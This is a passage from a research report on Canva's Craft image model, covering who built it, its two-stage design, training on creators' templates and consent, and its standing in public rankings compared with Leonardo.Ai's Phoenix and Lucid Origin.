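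### What Canva's executives and outside observers said in April 2026

The statements from the launch of Canva AI 2.0 have clearer sources, but they are about Canva's research in general and predate Craft by six months.

Capital Brief's *‘Biggest transformation yet’: Canva launches Canva AI 2.0* has the strongest wording. It says the Leonardo.Ai purchase made the rebuilt platform possible and "seeded" a research division of more than 120 people. The article lists Canva's press release and media briefing as its sources, and its author, Bronwen Clune, travelled to the launch event as Canva's guest. "Seeded" could be Canva's word or Clune's, because it doesn't appear in a quotation.

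In *Canva's Cameron Adams*, the interviewer paraphrases Adams as saying that Canva's focus on foundation models "really sharpened" after the acquisition. As one of the company's founders, Adams was in a good position to know, but the change could have come from new researchers, a larger budget or a change of strategy.

Liz Miller, an analyst at Constellation Research who attended the event, said Canva had bought a good image model and also gained a research team that became the foundation of its AI strategy. This is an outsider's judgement, and she gave no names or numbers to support it.

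Fortune (2026) credited Canva's acquisitions, including Leonardo.Ai, with helping it produce its own foundation models. It also listed Simtheory, which makes a platform for building AI agents, and Ortto, a marketing automation company. Canva had bought both only a week earlier, too late for either to have helped with models it was already announcing. The passage therefore doesn't show what any one acquisition contributed.

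These accounts all date from the same launch, and their writers probably heard much the same things from Canva. Still, Canva had little reason to exaggerate the importance of a company it had bought when it could have claimed all the work for itself. Leonardo.Ai's people probably mattered to Canva's research by April 2026, so some of them probably worked on the image model Canva launched that October.

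### CORE and Canva Research

That inference depends partly on whether CORE and Canva Research are the same group, which no source explains. Canva attributed its models to CORE in April and attributed Craft to Canva Research in October.

IT Brief Australia describes CORE (Canva Original Research and Exploration) as Canva's in-house AI research unit, whose researchers work on foundation models for image generation, style transfer and turning images into video. Canva Research is also an in-house AI lab and has produced an image generation model, so its name seems to be a shorter one for CORE.

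Canva Research could also be a team inside CORE, or a label that covers several groups. Leonardo.Ai released Lucid Origin under its own name in 2025, so Canva has had more than one group training image models before.

If the two names refer to one lab, Craft came from a division that, according to Capital Brief, grew out of Canva's purchase of Leonardo.Ai. If Canva Research is a separate lab, the April statements are weaker evidence about Craft.

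### Fiasson's move into Canva

Fiasson is the strongest personal link between Leonardo.Ai and Craft. *Jj Fiasson*, a profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists him as Canva's "Supergroup Lead, Generative AI" from June 2025 and as Leonardo.Ai's chief executive since January 2022, with no end date. Such profiles can go out of date, so he may no longer hold both jobs.

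If the June date is right, Fiasson took charge of generative AI at Canva about 16 months before Craft appeared and two months before Leonardo.Ai released Lucid Origin. He would have been able to move people between the two companies and decide which models they trained.

His influence was probably managerial, since his profile on The Org lists no research posts. According to the profile, he had previously cofounded Raini Studios, a blockchain gaming company, run a mortgage technology business and founded an IT services firm. Canva trusted Leonardo.Ai's founder with its generative AI work when it promoted him, but his promotion isn't evidence that the people who had trained Phoenix moved with him. No source confirms that Canva Research reports to him.

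### Why the matching headcounts prove little

Leonardo.Ai had 120 staff when Canva bought it, and Capital Brief put the research division's headcount at "more than 120" in April 2026. The similar figures do not establish that the Leonardo.Ai team became the division.

However, Leonardo.Ai's 120 included people outside research, while the 2026 figure covers only a research division. Constellation Research and IT Brief Australia report that CORE has more than 100 researchers, which fits Capital Brief's figure if some of the division's staff aren't researchers.

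CORE may also include some members of Canva's existing research and development team, which, according to How, had been building the Magic Studio tools since 2023.

CORE's total headcount doesn't show how many of its people came from Leonardo.Ai. Suppose that 40 of Leonardo.Ai's 120 staff were researchers. CORE would have 120 people if all 40 joined and Canva added 80 from elsewhere, or if only 10 joined and Canva added 110.

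The word "seeded" suggests that the division grew from a smaller group. If all 120 people had joined it in 2024, it would have started at roughly its present size, and Leonardo.Ai would have had nobody left to run its business.

### Recruitment, named researchers and departures

Job advertisements show that both companies were recruiting researchers within months of the sale. In *Head of AI Research* (2025), posted on 8 January, Canva sought someone to join its Generative AI Supergroup "in partnership with Leonardo.Ai". The supergroup therefore existed at least five months before the date The Org gives for Fiasson's appointment. The advertisement is also first-hand evidence that Canva was organising its AI research jointly with Leonardo.Ai by January, although it doesn't mention any particular model.

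Leonardo.Ai was recruiting under its own name later that month. *Senior Research Scientist* (2025) advertised a remote job based in China and described the company as ready to build a "world-class R&D team" whose work would serve nearly a quarter of a billion users. Leonardo.Ai had about 20 million registered users at the time, so most of those users must have been Canva's. Leonardo.Ai evidently expected its new researchers to work on Canva's products as well as its own.

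Because of this recruitment, "Leonardo.Ai's researchers" could include people who joined in 2025 and worked on Craft. They would not have been part of Canva's 2024 acquisition or worked on the original Phoenix. The October reports don't distinguish such recruits from the researchers who came with the acquisition.

One other research leader, Stef Corazza, is publicly named. Corazza's entry in a directory of conference speakers gives the title head of AI research at Canva and records an appearance at GTC 2026, a conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia. Canva had advertised that title a year earlier. The entry doesn't mention Leonardo.Ai or Craft, so it shows only that Canva's research had a leader other than Fiasson.

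Canva doesn't appear to have published a technical paper on Craft. A paper could settle much of this, because AI labs often list a model's contributors by name and sometimes say what each person did. There is also no known author list for Phoenix or Lucid Origin, so it isn't possible to compare the names.

Departures are just as hard to trace, because none of these accounts gives the number of people Canva acquired in 2024 who were still there two years later. The November 2026 restructuring came after Craft's launch, so it can't have affected who built Craft, but it will make later staff lists less reliable for showing who was there in October.

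### From two years to a month

The speed of Canva's research also affects who could have built Craft. According to Canva, as reported by IT Brief Australia, its first models took more than two years and new ones take as little as a month. Capital Brief and the interview with Adams give the same figures, but they probably took them from the same launch materials, so they add no support. The interview attributes the faster pace to advances in training, which Adams called a "really critical unlock" by the internal team.

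No source gives a start date for work on Craft. If it took two years, it started around October 2024, when Canva was launching Dream Lab, which used Phoenix. Leonardo.Ai's researchers were then the only people in the group known to have trained an image foundation model, so it would be surprising if Canva had started Craft without them. If Craft took a month, work began in September 2026. By then Canva had had two years to hire other specialists and train its existing staff, so it would have needed the original researchers less.

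The truth is probably between these extremes. "As little as a month" describes Canva's fastest case and covers training, evaluation and deployment, so it may leave out the earlier work of designing a model and preparing its data. A model trained from scratch would normally need more of that work than an adapted one. This makes it more likely that work on Craft started early and that the people who had made Phoenix took part, but how long other models took to develop doesn't show when Craft began.

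### Leonardo.Ai as a separate business

Some of Leonardo.Ai's staff kept working on its own products. Jessie Hughes of Leonardo.Ai told The Nudge Group that staying independent had mattered to the team because it let them keep releasing features quickly. The article describes weekly releases and calls the company "operationally independent" under Canva.

In *Head of People & Talent (Parental Leave Cover)* (2025), Leonardo.Ai advertised for a temporary head of human resources to fill in for its chief people officer and work with its executive team from January to November 2026. So in September 2025 Leonardo.Ai expected to have its own management throughout the period in which Canva finished and launched Craft. This makes posttoday's description of two teams working together plausible, since Leonardo.Ai could have lent researchers to the project without transferring them to Canva Research.

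The two companies still shared models. An undated Canva help page says some of the company's AI image tools use Leonardo.Ai's model through Canva's own interface, while the April interview with Adams describes Lucid Origin as the basis for all image generation in Canva. "Some" is the safer description, but either way, Canva relied on Leonardo.Ai's work for an important part of its product shortly before introducing Craft.

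People could sign in to Leonardo.Ai with a Canva account and send their pictures to a Canva design. Canva Business subscribers also received Leonardo.Ai's Essential plan, which came with 8,500 tokens a month, or credits for making images and videos. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that subscribers could use the tokens on Leonardo.Ai's own features or on models from other companies, including Veo and Kling.

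In 2026, fraudsters exploited this link through what Information Age calls "seat cycling". Each member of a Canva Business team, even on a free trial, received a separate allowance of tokens. A fraudster could add a member, sell access to that account, delete it once the buyer had used up the tokens, and then add another member. Capital Brief, which uncovered the practice, found sellers still advertising accounts on 17 August.

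Canva first restricted the benefit to paying Business customers and then withdrew it. In a notice to subscribers, Canva blamed fraudulent use and excluded new subscriptions from 31 August. Existing subscribers would lose the Essential plan on 30 September and move to the free allowance of 150 tokens a day, or about 4,500 a month, roughly half the previous amount. Information Age reports that a high-quality eight-second video uses around 2,500 tokens, far more than the daily allowance.

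The change took effect three weeks before Craft's launch, but Canva's notice is about subscriptions and doesn't mention any change to the companies' research. Leonardo.Ai continued to sell the Essential plan separately, and people could still sign in with their Canva accounts.

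## How Craft works and what its design shows about its origins

Canva has outlined Craft's design and training. Some of what it describes resembles Leonardo.Ai's earlier work, and some resembles work that Canva probably began before it bought the company.

### From prompt to image

Craft uses two models. According to 송, the planning model interprets the prompt and decides which elements the picture will contain, their relative sizes and positions, where the text goes, and which element viewers should notice first. The rendering model then draws the picture from this plan at a resolution of up to 2K, or roughly 2,000 pixels across.

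Suppose someone asks for a poster for the Harbour Jazz Quartet, playing at the Town Hall at 8 pm on Saturday 13 March, with a saxophonist under a street lamp. Canva doesn't appear to have published a real plan, so the one below is an example with invented numbers. The canvas is 1,600 pixels wide and 2,000 high, and positions are in pixels from the top left corner.

| Element | Left | Top | Width | Height | Prominence |
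|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: "Harbour Jazz Quartet" | 100 | 100 | 1,400 | 300 | 1 |
| Saxophonist under a street lamp | 450 | 450 | 700 | 1,050 | 2 |
| Text: "Saturday 13 March, 8 pm" | 100 | 1,560 | 1,400 | 160 | 3 |
| Text: "Town Hall" | 100 | 1,760 | 1,400 | 110 | 4 |
| Background: dark blue street at night | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 5 |

The four numbers for each element define a rectangle called a bounding box. Here the band's name has equal margins of 100 pixels on either side, and its box ends 50 pixels above the saxophonist's. Software can check these margins and gaps before the design is rendered.

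The rendering model then has to produce one coherent picture, including details that aren't in the plan, such as lamplight falling on the musician's shoulders and lettering that suits a jazz poster. Journalists haven't reported whether the rendering model uses diffusion. If it does, the plan provides much of the rough layout that the earliest steps would otherwise form from noise.

Canva separates the stages because commercial graphics have strict requirements. 송 explains that in an advertisement, the product may have to be in a particular place, the headline has to be readable, and there must be room for a phrase such as "Buy now". A general image model has to meet all these requirements while also generating the product's appearance.

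A plan could also make corrections easier. To change the concert time to 7 pm, Craft would need to edit one entry and redraw one box. EconoTimes reports that Canva credits the architecture with allowing more targeted changes like this, and that more advanced editing features are still to come. But the plan alone wouldn't protect the rest of the poster. If the rendering model redrew everything, the saxophonist could stay in the same place but get a different face, so Craft would also need a way to preserve the pixels outside the box.

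### Training on templates

Canva trained Craft on templates that include posters, presentations, menus, infographics and social media posts. A Canva template is a layered file, so it records the wording and layout as well as the appearance. For a poster copied from the web, software would have to estimate the wording and layout from the pixels.

One poster template could therefore help train both models. The training program could give the planning model a description of the poster and compare its plan with the designer's layout. It could then give the rendering model the designer's layout and compare its picture with the finished poster. This is an inference from the file format, since Canva hasn't explained how it prepared the data.

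According to 송, Canva also used supervised fine-tuning (on chosen examples of good results) and reinforcement learning, and took feedback from professional designers. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each picture, and designers can't judge millions of them. A common solution is to show people pairs of pictures and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. If it gives pictures A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a designer prefers A is

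P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two pictures have equal scores, the predicted chance that a designer prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring picture to about 73%. The reward model can then score new pictures without a designer present. However, the image model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, for example by making every headline enormous because designers tended to prefer larger ones. Canva hasn't said whether it used a reward model, or whether it used the designers' feedback in reinforcement learning at all. It also had designers and researchers judge more than 25,000 pairs of images, but it describes that as evaluation, not training.

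The planning model probably didn't learn everything it needed from templates. It has to understand requests in ordinary language, and Craft can write text in 55 languages. Developers usually get these abilities by starting with a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. Taken literally, Canva's claim to have trained Craft from scratch means it didn't build the planning model on another company's language model, but the statement quoted by Europa Press doesn't cover the two parts separately.

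### Whether Craft learned from photographs

The aggregator gen-ai.news' *Canva Releases AI Image Generator That Wasn’t Trained on Photographs* (2026) contrasts Craft with models such as Stable Diffusion, which learned from photographs and other images collected from the web. EconoTimes likewise reports that Craft's training examples were designed materials "rather than photographs". According to 송, Canva made the narrower claim that the training didn't centre on photographs, and posttoday similarly writes that Canva used templates instead of ordinary photographs alone.

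The narrower version is almost certainly right. Many templates contain photographs, so a model trained only on templates would still learn from food pictures in menus and portraits in event posters. Canva also promotes Craft for photorealistic images, and the model could hardly have learned to draw convincing faces from typography. gen-ai.news describes Craft as oriented towards graphic design instead of photorealism, which doesn't fit Canva's description.

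The size of the collection is another reason for doubt. Stable Diffusion's developers used more than two billion captioned images, whereas Canva mentions millions of templates. Later developers have used far fewer images, such as about 25 million for the 2023 model PixArt-α, but a few million templates would still be a small collection for pre-training an image model. Canva may have added other images, possibly including photographs from its own library, but it hasn't published a full list of the training data.

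### Template authors' consent

gen-ai.news also suggests that training on templates avoids some of the copyright concerns about photographs. That depends on whether the people who made the templates agreed. Many of them are outside designers, whom Canva calls Creators.

In October 2023, Perkins, Canva's chief executive, pledged to use creators' work for AI training only if they opted in, according to Startup Daily's *Canva earmarks $200 million in royalty payments for new AI platform* (2023). But ABS-CBN's *Canva launches new AI-powered design apps, $200-M fund to pay creators* reported that creators could opt out. Only an opt-out rule would let Canva use the work of designers who never read the notice.

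Later evidence points to an opt-out system. *Does Canva (Magic Studio) train on your data?*, a page on the data-policy tracking site BAA Atlas, says that creators can opt out of having their templates used for training. In a notice about a contributor agreement that took effect on 14 January 2026, Canva told creators that they could manage AI opt-outs in their privacy settings or through an existing form. Anyone who left templates on the platform would be treated as accepting the new agreement. Some templates may therefore have been used to train Craft only because their creators hadn't objected. It isn't known how many creators opted out, or whether Canva removed their work before training the model.

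In the same notice, Canva reminded contributors that it doesn't accept AI-generated content, which supports its description of the templates as human-made. Contributors may not all have followed this rule, but Canva also told them that it might use automated tools to review their work.

Canva did offer payment through a US$200 million fund, which was to run for three years and give participating creators a bonus, then monthly payments for as long as Canva used their work. techyes' *Canva magic studio ai design new tools* (2023) quotes Adams as telling The Verge that the amount would depend on factors such as how much content a creator had contributed and how often it had been used. He also said that Canva hadn't trained its new Magic Studio products on creators' data. The three years ended in October 2026, the month Craft launched, and it is unclear whether Canva has extended the fund.

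Canva has separate rules for users' own designs. BAA Atlas reports that Canva's AI training settings are on by default for Free and Pro accounts, and that Canva excludes content from business and education accounts. The Phoblographer quotes a clause in the terms of use that allows Canva to use users' designs if they opt in, which is hard to reconcile with a setting that is on by default. These settings may not have affected Craft, since Canva says the templates used to train it came from the content library.

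Some institutions want firmer proof of consent. The University of Edinburgh's *Creating OERs & Canva Gen AI Features* advises people making open educational resources, which anyone may reuse, to avoid AI-generated material unless the model's training data had copyright clearance with the creators' consent. The guide found that Canva was trying to train on content it had permission to use, but also relied on partners' open-source models, which made the legal status of the results uncertain. If Canva trained Craft entirely in-house, the problem with partners' models doesn't apply to it, but an opt-out system might still fall short of the university's standard.

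### Distillation and the faster versions

Canva is developing two faster versions, which 久遠 calls Craft-fast and Craft-ultrafast. EconoTimes reports that Canva is using model distillation and a custom inference engine to develop them, and that it hasn't given a release date.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the results of another, the teacher. In a hypothetical example, the teacher is a diffusion model that makes a picture in 50 noise-removal steps. The training program records the partly cleaned picture after every ten steps and trains the student to go from each recorded picture to the next in a single step, so the student needs only five steps. If the teacher ran its network twice per step, with and without the prompt, the student can learn to produce the combined result in one run, which reduces the total from 100 runs to five.

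At 0.05 seconds a run, rendering would fall from 5 seconds to 0.25. The whole job would speed up by a smaller factor, because distilling the rendering model doesn't speed up anything else. If planning and other work took 0.75 seconds, the total would fall from 5.75 seconds to 1. Quality may also fall, since the student model has fewer runs in which to correct a badly formed letter.

An inference engine is the software that runs a trained model. It can process several people's requests together, or store each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory the weights need. Canva hasn't said which of these methods its engine uses.

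An old Leonardo.Ai model could in principle have been Craft's teacher, because distillation can pass on a model's behavior without copying its weights. But the reports mention distillation only for the faster versions of Craft, and the obvious teacher for those is Craft itself.

### From a flat image to Magic Layers

Craft starts from a list of elements but produces a flat image. Users can convert the image into an editable design using Canva's Magic Layers tool.

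On the jazz poster, this software would have to find the saxophonist and the words and separate them from the street behind. A bounding box makes the search much easier. If the box places the band's name between 100 and 400 pixels from the top, the software won't treat a lit shop sign elsewhere in the background as part of the headline. The plan would also supply the exact wording, so the software wouldn't need to read the letters. It would still have to trace their edges, because a box around a word also contains night sky.

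It isn't clear whether Craft passes its plan to Magic Layers. posttoday, which calls the tool Canva Magic, reports that it came out the year before Craft. If that is right, Magic Layers must be able to work on images that have no plan, and could find the boxes by analysing the picture.

### Earlier plan-then-render research

Researchers had published the basic idea well before Canva launched Craft. In *LLM-grounded Diffusion* (2023), Lian, Li and colleagues had a language model list objects with a bounding box for each, then steered Stable Diffusion to draw each object in its box, without retraining either model. The method doubled Stable Diffusion's average accuracy on prompts that tested properties such as the number and position of objects. The test favoured their approach, since a list of boxes specifies both.

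Jia and colleagues applied a similar division to graphic design in *COLE* (2023). A language model expanded a short request into descriptions of the images and the wording. Diffusion models made the images, and another model used these to choose the font, size and position of the text. Ordinary software then drew the letters, so they stayed editable. Craft instead plans the text before it makes the picture and draws the letters as pixels, so its images need Magic Layers afterwards.

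*CreatiPoster* (Zhang et al., 2025) came closer to the order in which Craft works. Its first model wrote a specification of every layer, including its position, content, style and place in the hierarchy. A second model then made a background to fit those layers. In January 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-Image, which also has two stages. Its first model produces a compact code for the whole picture, and a diffusion model turns the code into a detailed image. A person couldn't read or correct this code as they could the plan for the jazz poster, because it isn't a list of boxes.

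Canva Research could therefore have learned the approach from published papers. The two earliest came out before Canva bought Leonardo.Ai, so a two-stage design alone is poor evidence of who worked on Craft.

### Comparison with Phoenix and Lucid Origin

Leonardo.Ai published little about how its models work, so the comparison relies mostly on what the companies advertised.

| | Craft | Phoenix | Lucid Origin |
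|---|---|---|---|
| Separate planning stage | Yes | None described | None described |
| Image size | Up to 2K | About 5 megapixels on Leonardo.Ai's platform | Full HD |
| Text in images | 55 languages | Legible words, sometimes whole sentences | Clean text |
| Known training data | Canva's templates | Licensed, synthetic and publicly available data | Curated images from undisclosed sources |
| Trained from scratch | Yes, according to Canva | Yes, according to companies hosting it | Not known |

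The planning stage is the clearest difference. Leonardo.Ai could have used one without mentioning it, but a company promoting its model's ability to follow long prompts would have had good reason to mention it.

A square Craft image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels would have about 4.2 million pixels. That is more than three times as many as the square images Phoenix made in Dream Lab had, but fewer than Leonardo.Ai advertised for Phoenix, so Craft's resolution is less of an advance than it may seem.

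The aims overlap more than the methods. TechRadar's *Canva unveils new image generator powered by* (2024) reported that Dream Lab, running on Phoenix, could produce photorealistic portraits and pictures with several subjects. A plan helps with several subjects by giving each one its own space.

### Which features point to Leonardo.Ai

Leonardo.Ai's experience would have been most useful for Craft's rendering model, which has to draw realistic people and legible words. Leonardo.Ai's researchers had already trained a model to do both. Because Canva already employed them, Leonardo.Ai is the most likely source of the skills needed to build the rendering model, although many other companies had people with these skills by 2026 and Canva could have hired some of them.

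The planning model looks more like Canva's own work. It does a similar job to the Canva Design Model, which Canva probably started before the acquisition. Canva's Danny Wu told The Letter Two in 2025 that the company had focused on making that model understand design instead of trying to build a general-purpose one. Canva Research may have adapted the Design Model to write Craft's plans, or reused its training data, but no source confirms either.

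The templates and Magic Layers also suggest a Canva origin, since Canva had a large template library long before it bought Leonardo.Ai. The emphasis on changing one element at a time does too, because Canva had already credited this capability to the Canva Design Model in the April 2026 announcement reproduced by Agile Brand Guide.

Designers' feedback is harder to attribute to either company. Canva employs designers and has many more among its creators, but Leonardo.Ai had also relied on people with art and photography backgrounds to choose the images for Lucid Origin.

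Craft's other features reveal very little about its origins. Reinforcement learning and distillation are standard methods, and many image models offer a choice of shapes and high resolution. Canva and Leonardo.Ai both had free users to serve, so either could have pushed for cheaper inference.

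## Rankings and tests of Craft against earlier models

Craft is very probably a better image model than Phoenix or Lucid Origin. It entered one public ranking near the top, while Leonardo.Ai's models are in the lower half of other rankings. But nobody appears to have published a direct comparison, so it is hard to tell how much better Craft is.

### How Design Arena turns votes into ratings

Craft's ranking comes from Design Arena, a website where visitors vote on AI-generated designs. Arcada Labs, a company founded in 2025, runs it.

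Design Arena's *Methodology* describes each voting session as a small tournament. A visitor enters a prompt, which the site sends to four randomly selected models. The visitor picks the better of two unlabelled pictures, then does the same with the other two. The two winners then face each other, as do the two losers. These votes settle first and last place, and a fifth vote decides second and third. All five votes count equally.

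To combine votes from many sessions, Design Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each image model a strength, s, and the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The site converts each strength into a rating, R = 400 × log₁₀(s). In terms of ratings, the same chance is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

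Suppose A and B are the only models, and A wins 64 of their 100 contests. Both start with a strength of 1. The program divides each model's wins by the sum of 1 / (s_A + s_B) over all the contests, which is 100 × 1/2 = 50. A's new strength is 64 / 50 = 1.28, and B's is 36 / 50 = 0.72. Their ratings are about 43 and −57. Putting that 100-point gap into the second formula gives 64% again.

With dozens of models, a change in one model's estimated strength affects the others, so the program repeats the calculation until the estimates settle, up to 200 times. The ratings can then be used to predict results between models that were never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. This treats quality as a single scale, which is a simplification when one model is better at faces and another at lettering.

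The predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them. Ratings from different sites therefore can't be compared.

### Craft's debut

Craft debuted in fourth place overall. It ranked first of 87 models in portraits, first of 85 in landscapes, second in abstract images and fourth in products.

Craft ranked fourth, behind three models from one company. Canva is second among AI labs only if each company is counted once, by its best model. A single company, OpenAI, also held the top three places for art on the rival voting site Arena (2026) on 29 November, with Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 fourth. Craft isn't in the top 15 on that list. Arena may not have tested it, or voters there may like it less.

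It is unclear how many votes Craft's debut ranking was based on. Design Arena treats a model's results as preliminary until it has been in enough comparisons, typically 200. For a model that wins half of 200 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, or nearly 50 rating points. The gaps between top models can be much smaller. On Arena's art list, four points separate fourth place from sixth, and a model with a four-point lead should win only 50.6% of the time.

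Category rankings need many votes to become reliable. If Design Arena draws four models at random from 87, each model appears in about one session in 22 and averages 2.5 comparisons per appearance. The category would need about 1,740 sessions for a model to reach 200 comparisons.

Canva designed Craft to plan a layout before drawing it, but images in categories such as portraits and landscapes rarely need a headline or a space for a date. Craft's two first places are good evidence that it makes attractive pictures, but much weaker evidence that it makes good posters and menus.

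Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* reports that Design Arena's main paying customers are labs whose models it ranks. Sacra describes this as a structural tension, not as evidence of altered results. It isn't known whether Canva is a customer. Hiding the models' names keeps voters from favouring a brand, but it wouldn't prevent bias in how the site selects models or calculates scores.

Craft's ranking in December 2026 is unknown. EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (19 November 2026) places SenseNova U1 Pro, a Chinese model, sixth for image generation, behind models from OpenAI's GPT Image 2.x series, but doesn't mention Craft. Craft may have risen or fallen since October, as new models arrived and more votes corrected its early rating.

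### Where Phoenix and Lucid Origin stand

Design Arena doesn't seem to offer a direct comparison with Leonardo.Ai's models. Its *Changelog* (2025), which covers additions up to 28 October 2025, lists other image models added in the three months after Lucid Origin's launch, including Qwen Image, Recraft V3 and Seedream 4.0, but neither Lucid Origin nor Phoenix. The site may have added them in the following year. It may also have then removed them, since it had already dropped several language models for poor results.

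The best substitute is Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which covers 165 models released up to September 2026, the month before Craft's launch. Artificial Analysis shows people a prompt and two pictures and asks which picture reflects the prompt better. It generates more than 700 images with each model, in styles including portraits, nature and art.

| Model | Released | Rank | Rating | 95% margin |
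|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 1 | 1,195 | ±9 |
| Lucid Origin Ultra | August 2025 | 94 | 913 | ±7 |
| Lucid Origin Fast | August 2025 | 99 | 901 | ±7 |
| Phoenix 1.0 Ultra | December 2024 | 128 | 842 | ±9 |
| Phoenix 0.9 Ultra | June 2024 | 132 | 833 | ±7 |
| Phoenix 1.0 Fast | December 2024 | 136 | 822 | ±8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 165 | 455 | ±13 |

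Leonardo.Ai kept working on Phoenix after the sale. The model was at version 0.9 when Canva agreed to buy the company, and version 1.0 followed that December. Voters barely distinguish the Ultra modes of the two versions, whose nine-point gap is within the margin of error. Lucid Origin was a clearer advance. If Artificial Analysis uses the usual 400-point scale, Lucid Origin Ultra should beat Phoenix 1.0 Ultra about 60% of the time.

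Leonardo.Ai nevertheless lost ground to its competitors. Of the listed models released by June 2024, only Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3 Large have higher ratings than Phoenix 0.9 Ultra, and Stable Diffusion 3 Large's lead is too small to be meaningful. Canva was therefore buying one of the strongest image models of the time. Of the listed models released by August 2025, nine have higher ratings than Lucid Origin Ultra. These positions are approximate because they rely on current ratings and leave out any models that Artificial Analysis has removed.

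Fourth place on this list would be a large improvement over Leonardo's earlier models. Grok Imagine Image 2.0, which holds that position, should beat Lucid Origin Ultra about 80% of the time and Phoenix 1.0 Ultra about 86%. Craft could have a similar advantage if it ranked as high here as on Design Arena, but the two sites have different voters, prompts and competitors.

A more cautious comparison uses models that both sites have tested. In 2025, Design Arena included Seedream 4.0 and Imagen 4 Ultra. On Artificial Analysis' list, both are at least 84 points above Lucid Origin Ultra, enough to beat it about 62% of the time. If either was still on Design Arena in October 2026, Craft almost certainly ranked above it, since a single company held all three places above Craft and these models come from two different ones, ByteDance and Google. Voters would therefore probably prefer Craft to Lucid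 Origin, but this comparison doesn't show by how much.

Arena's results also put Lucid Origin well behind the leaders. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) reproduces Arena's overall ranking from February, which placed Lucid Origin 38th of 46 models. Its rating was 1,015 and the leader's was 1,248, which means the leader should have beaten it about 79% of the time. Its rating was based on 287,569 votes, so chance can't explain the gap. By late November, Arena ranked Lucid Origin 77th of 88 for art.

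For commercial design, which is closer to what Canva's customers do, Arena ranks Lucid Origin 80th in an undated list of at least 87 models. GLM-Image, the two-stage model from Z.ai, ranks five places higher than Lucid Origin in that list but four places lower for art. Those gaps may be too small to mean much, but Lucid Origin's poor result in commercial design would have given Canva a good reason to want a model made for that work.

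### Canva's own comparisons

Canva compared Craft with leading models in an internal test of more than 25,000 image pairs. When designers' judgements conflicted with automated scores, Canva gave priority to the designers. This was sensible, because software can check whether a poster contains the requested words more easily than it can judge whether people would find the poster appealing.

Canva doesn't appear to have published the win rates. It is also unclear whether Phoenix or Lucid Origin was among the competitors. Canva owns both and could easily have tested them, but neither would have counted as a leading model in 2026 by these rankings.

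The number of judgements does allow a calculation of the sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of pairs. For a win rate p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 25,000 pairs and a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is 0.6 percentage points. If Canva had divided the pairs equally among five competitors, each comparison would have had 5,000 pairs and a margin of error of 1.4 points. A 52% win rate against one competitor would be good evidence of a small but real lead on that test.

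The formula assumes that the prompts and judges are a random sample of the ones that matter, so it doesn't account for bias in how Canva chose them. Suppose Craft wins 60% of comparisons on posters but only 45% on photographs. It would win 57% overall if four-fifths of the prompts asked for posters and the rest for photographs, but 48% if those shares were reversed. Both tests could use 25,000 pairs and have the same tiny sampling error, yet they would disagree about which model is better, and adding more pairs wouldn't fix that.

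The choice of judges could also bias the result. Professional designers may care more about spacing than a café owner does, and people who had worked on Craft might recognise its pictures even without a label. If Canva also used the comparisons to choose between versions of Craft, the winning version would tend to look better on those prompts than on new ones.

Even the 0.6-point margin may be too small, because judgements of the same prompt are not fully independent. If the 25,000 pairs came from 500 prompts, and everyone agreed on each prompt, the test would contain only 500 independent results and the margin would be 4.4 points.

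An independent review could avoid some of these problems, but none seems to have tested Craft systematically by early December 2026. Phoenix and Lucid Origin were still available to developers in September, according to Artificial Analysis, so a reviewer could give all three models the same requests for posters and menus and ask people which results they prefer, without telling them which model made each one. Two hundred comparisons would be enough to confirm a preference as large as 80% to 20%.

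### Rankings and credit

Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show who deserved credit for the improvement, because voters judge only the pictures. The same rendering model would give Craft the same rating whether researchers from Leonardo.Ai or people Canva hired in 2026 built the model.

Craft's first place in portraits doesn't show that Leonardo.Ai influenced the model. Phoenix could already produce photorealistic portraits, but most developers of image models work on faces, and better training data or more computing power could also have put Craft first. A poor result wouldn't have ruled out Leonardo.Ai's involvement either, because the same researchers can build a weaker model with less time or data.

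Canva could learn more by testing Craft's parts separately. For example, it could run the rendering model with and without a plan to measure how much the planning stage helps. It would still need a record of who built that stage to credit anyone for the difference.

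## Costs and Canva's continued use of outside models

Voters on ranking sites don't see what a picture costs to make, but Canva pays for the computing, so it had a financial reason as well as a creative one to build its own models. In August 2026, the cost of other companies' models was still high enough to slow Canva's growth.

### The case for owning models

When Canva launched Canva AI 2.0 in April 2026, Obrecht, its chief operating officer, said that investors' money could not pay for users' AI indefinitely (Gordon, 2026, *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools*). With 265 million people using Canva each month, he said, the company had to own its models and the infrastructure that runs them.

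Canva AI 2.0 made this more urgent. Canva's earlier AI tools mostly did one thing at a time, such as generating a picture, but the new product can carry out a whole job. In Gordon's example, it searches the web for technology news overnight, works out what is trending, then makes and schedules social media posts about it. Several of these steps need a model, so one request can cost far more than generating one picture.

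Canva also planned to control costs through its prices. Free users would get its basic AI and a few credits for premium models, while the most expensive plan would cost $100 a month. Obrecht called that plan "almost all-you-can-eat", though it limited use of the most powerful models. He said Canva was also exploring ways to run AI on people's own devices, which would take some of the computing off its servers.

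### The speed and cost claims

Canva claimed large savings for the three models it named at the launch. Capital Brief's *‘Biggest transformation yet’* gives the figures, each relative to "comparable frontier alternatives". The last column converts each claimed saving into a percentage.

| Model | Task | Speed | Cost | Cost as a share of the alternative's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid Origin | Image generation | 5 times faster | 30 times cheaper | 3.3% |
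| Proteus | Style transfer | 2 times faster | 23 times cheaper | 4.3% |
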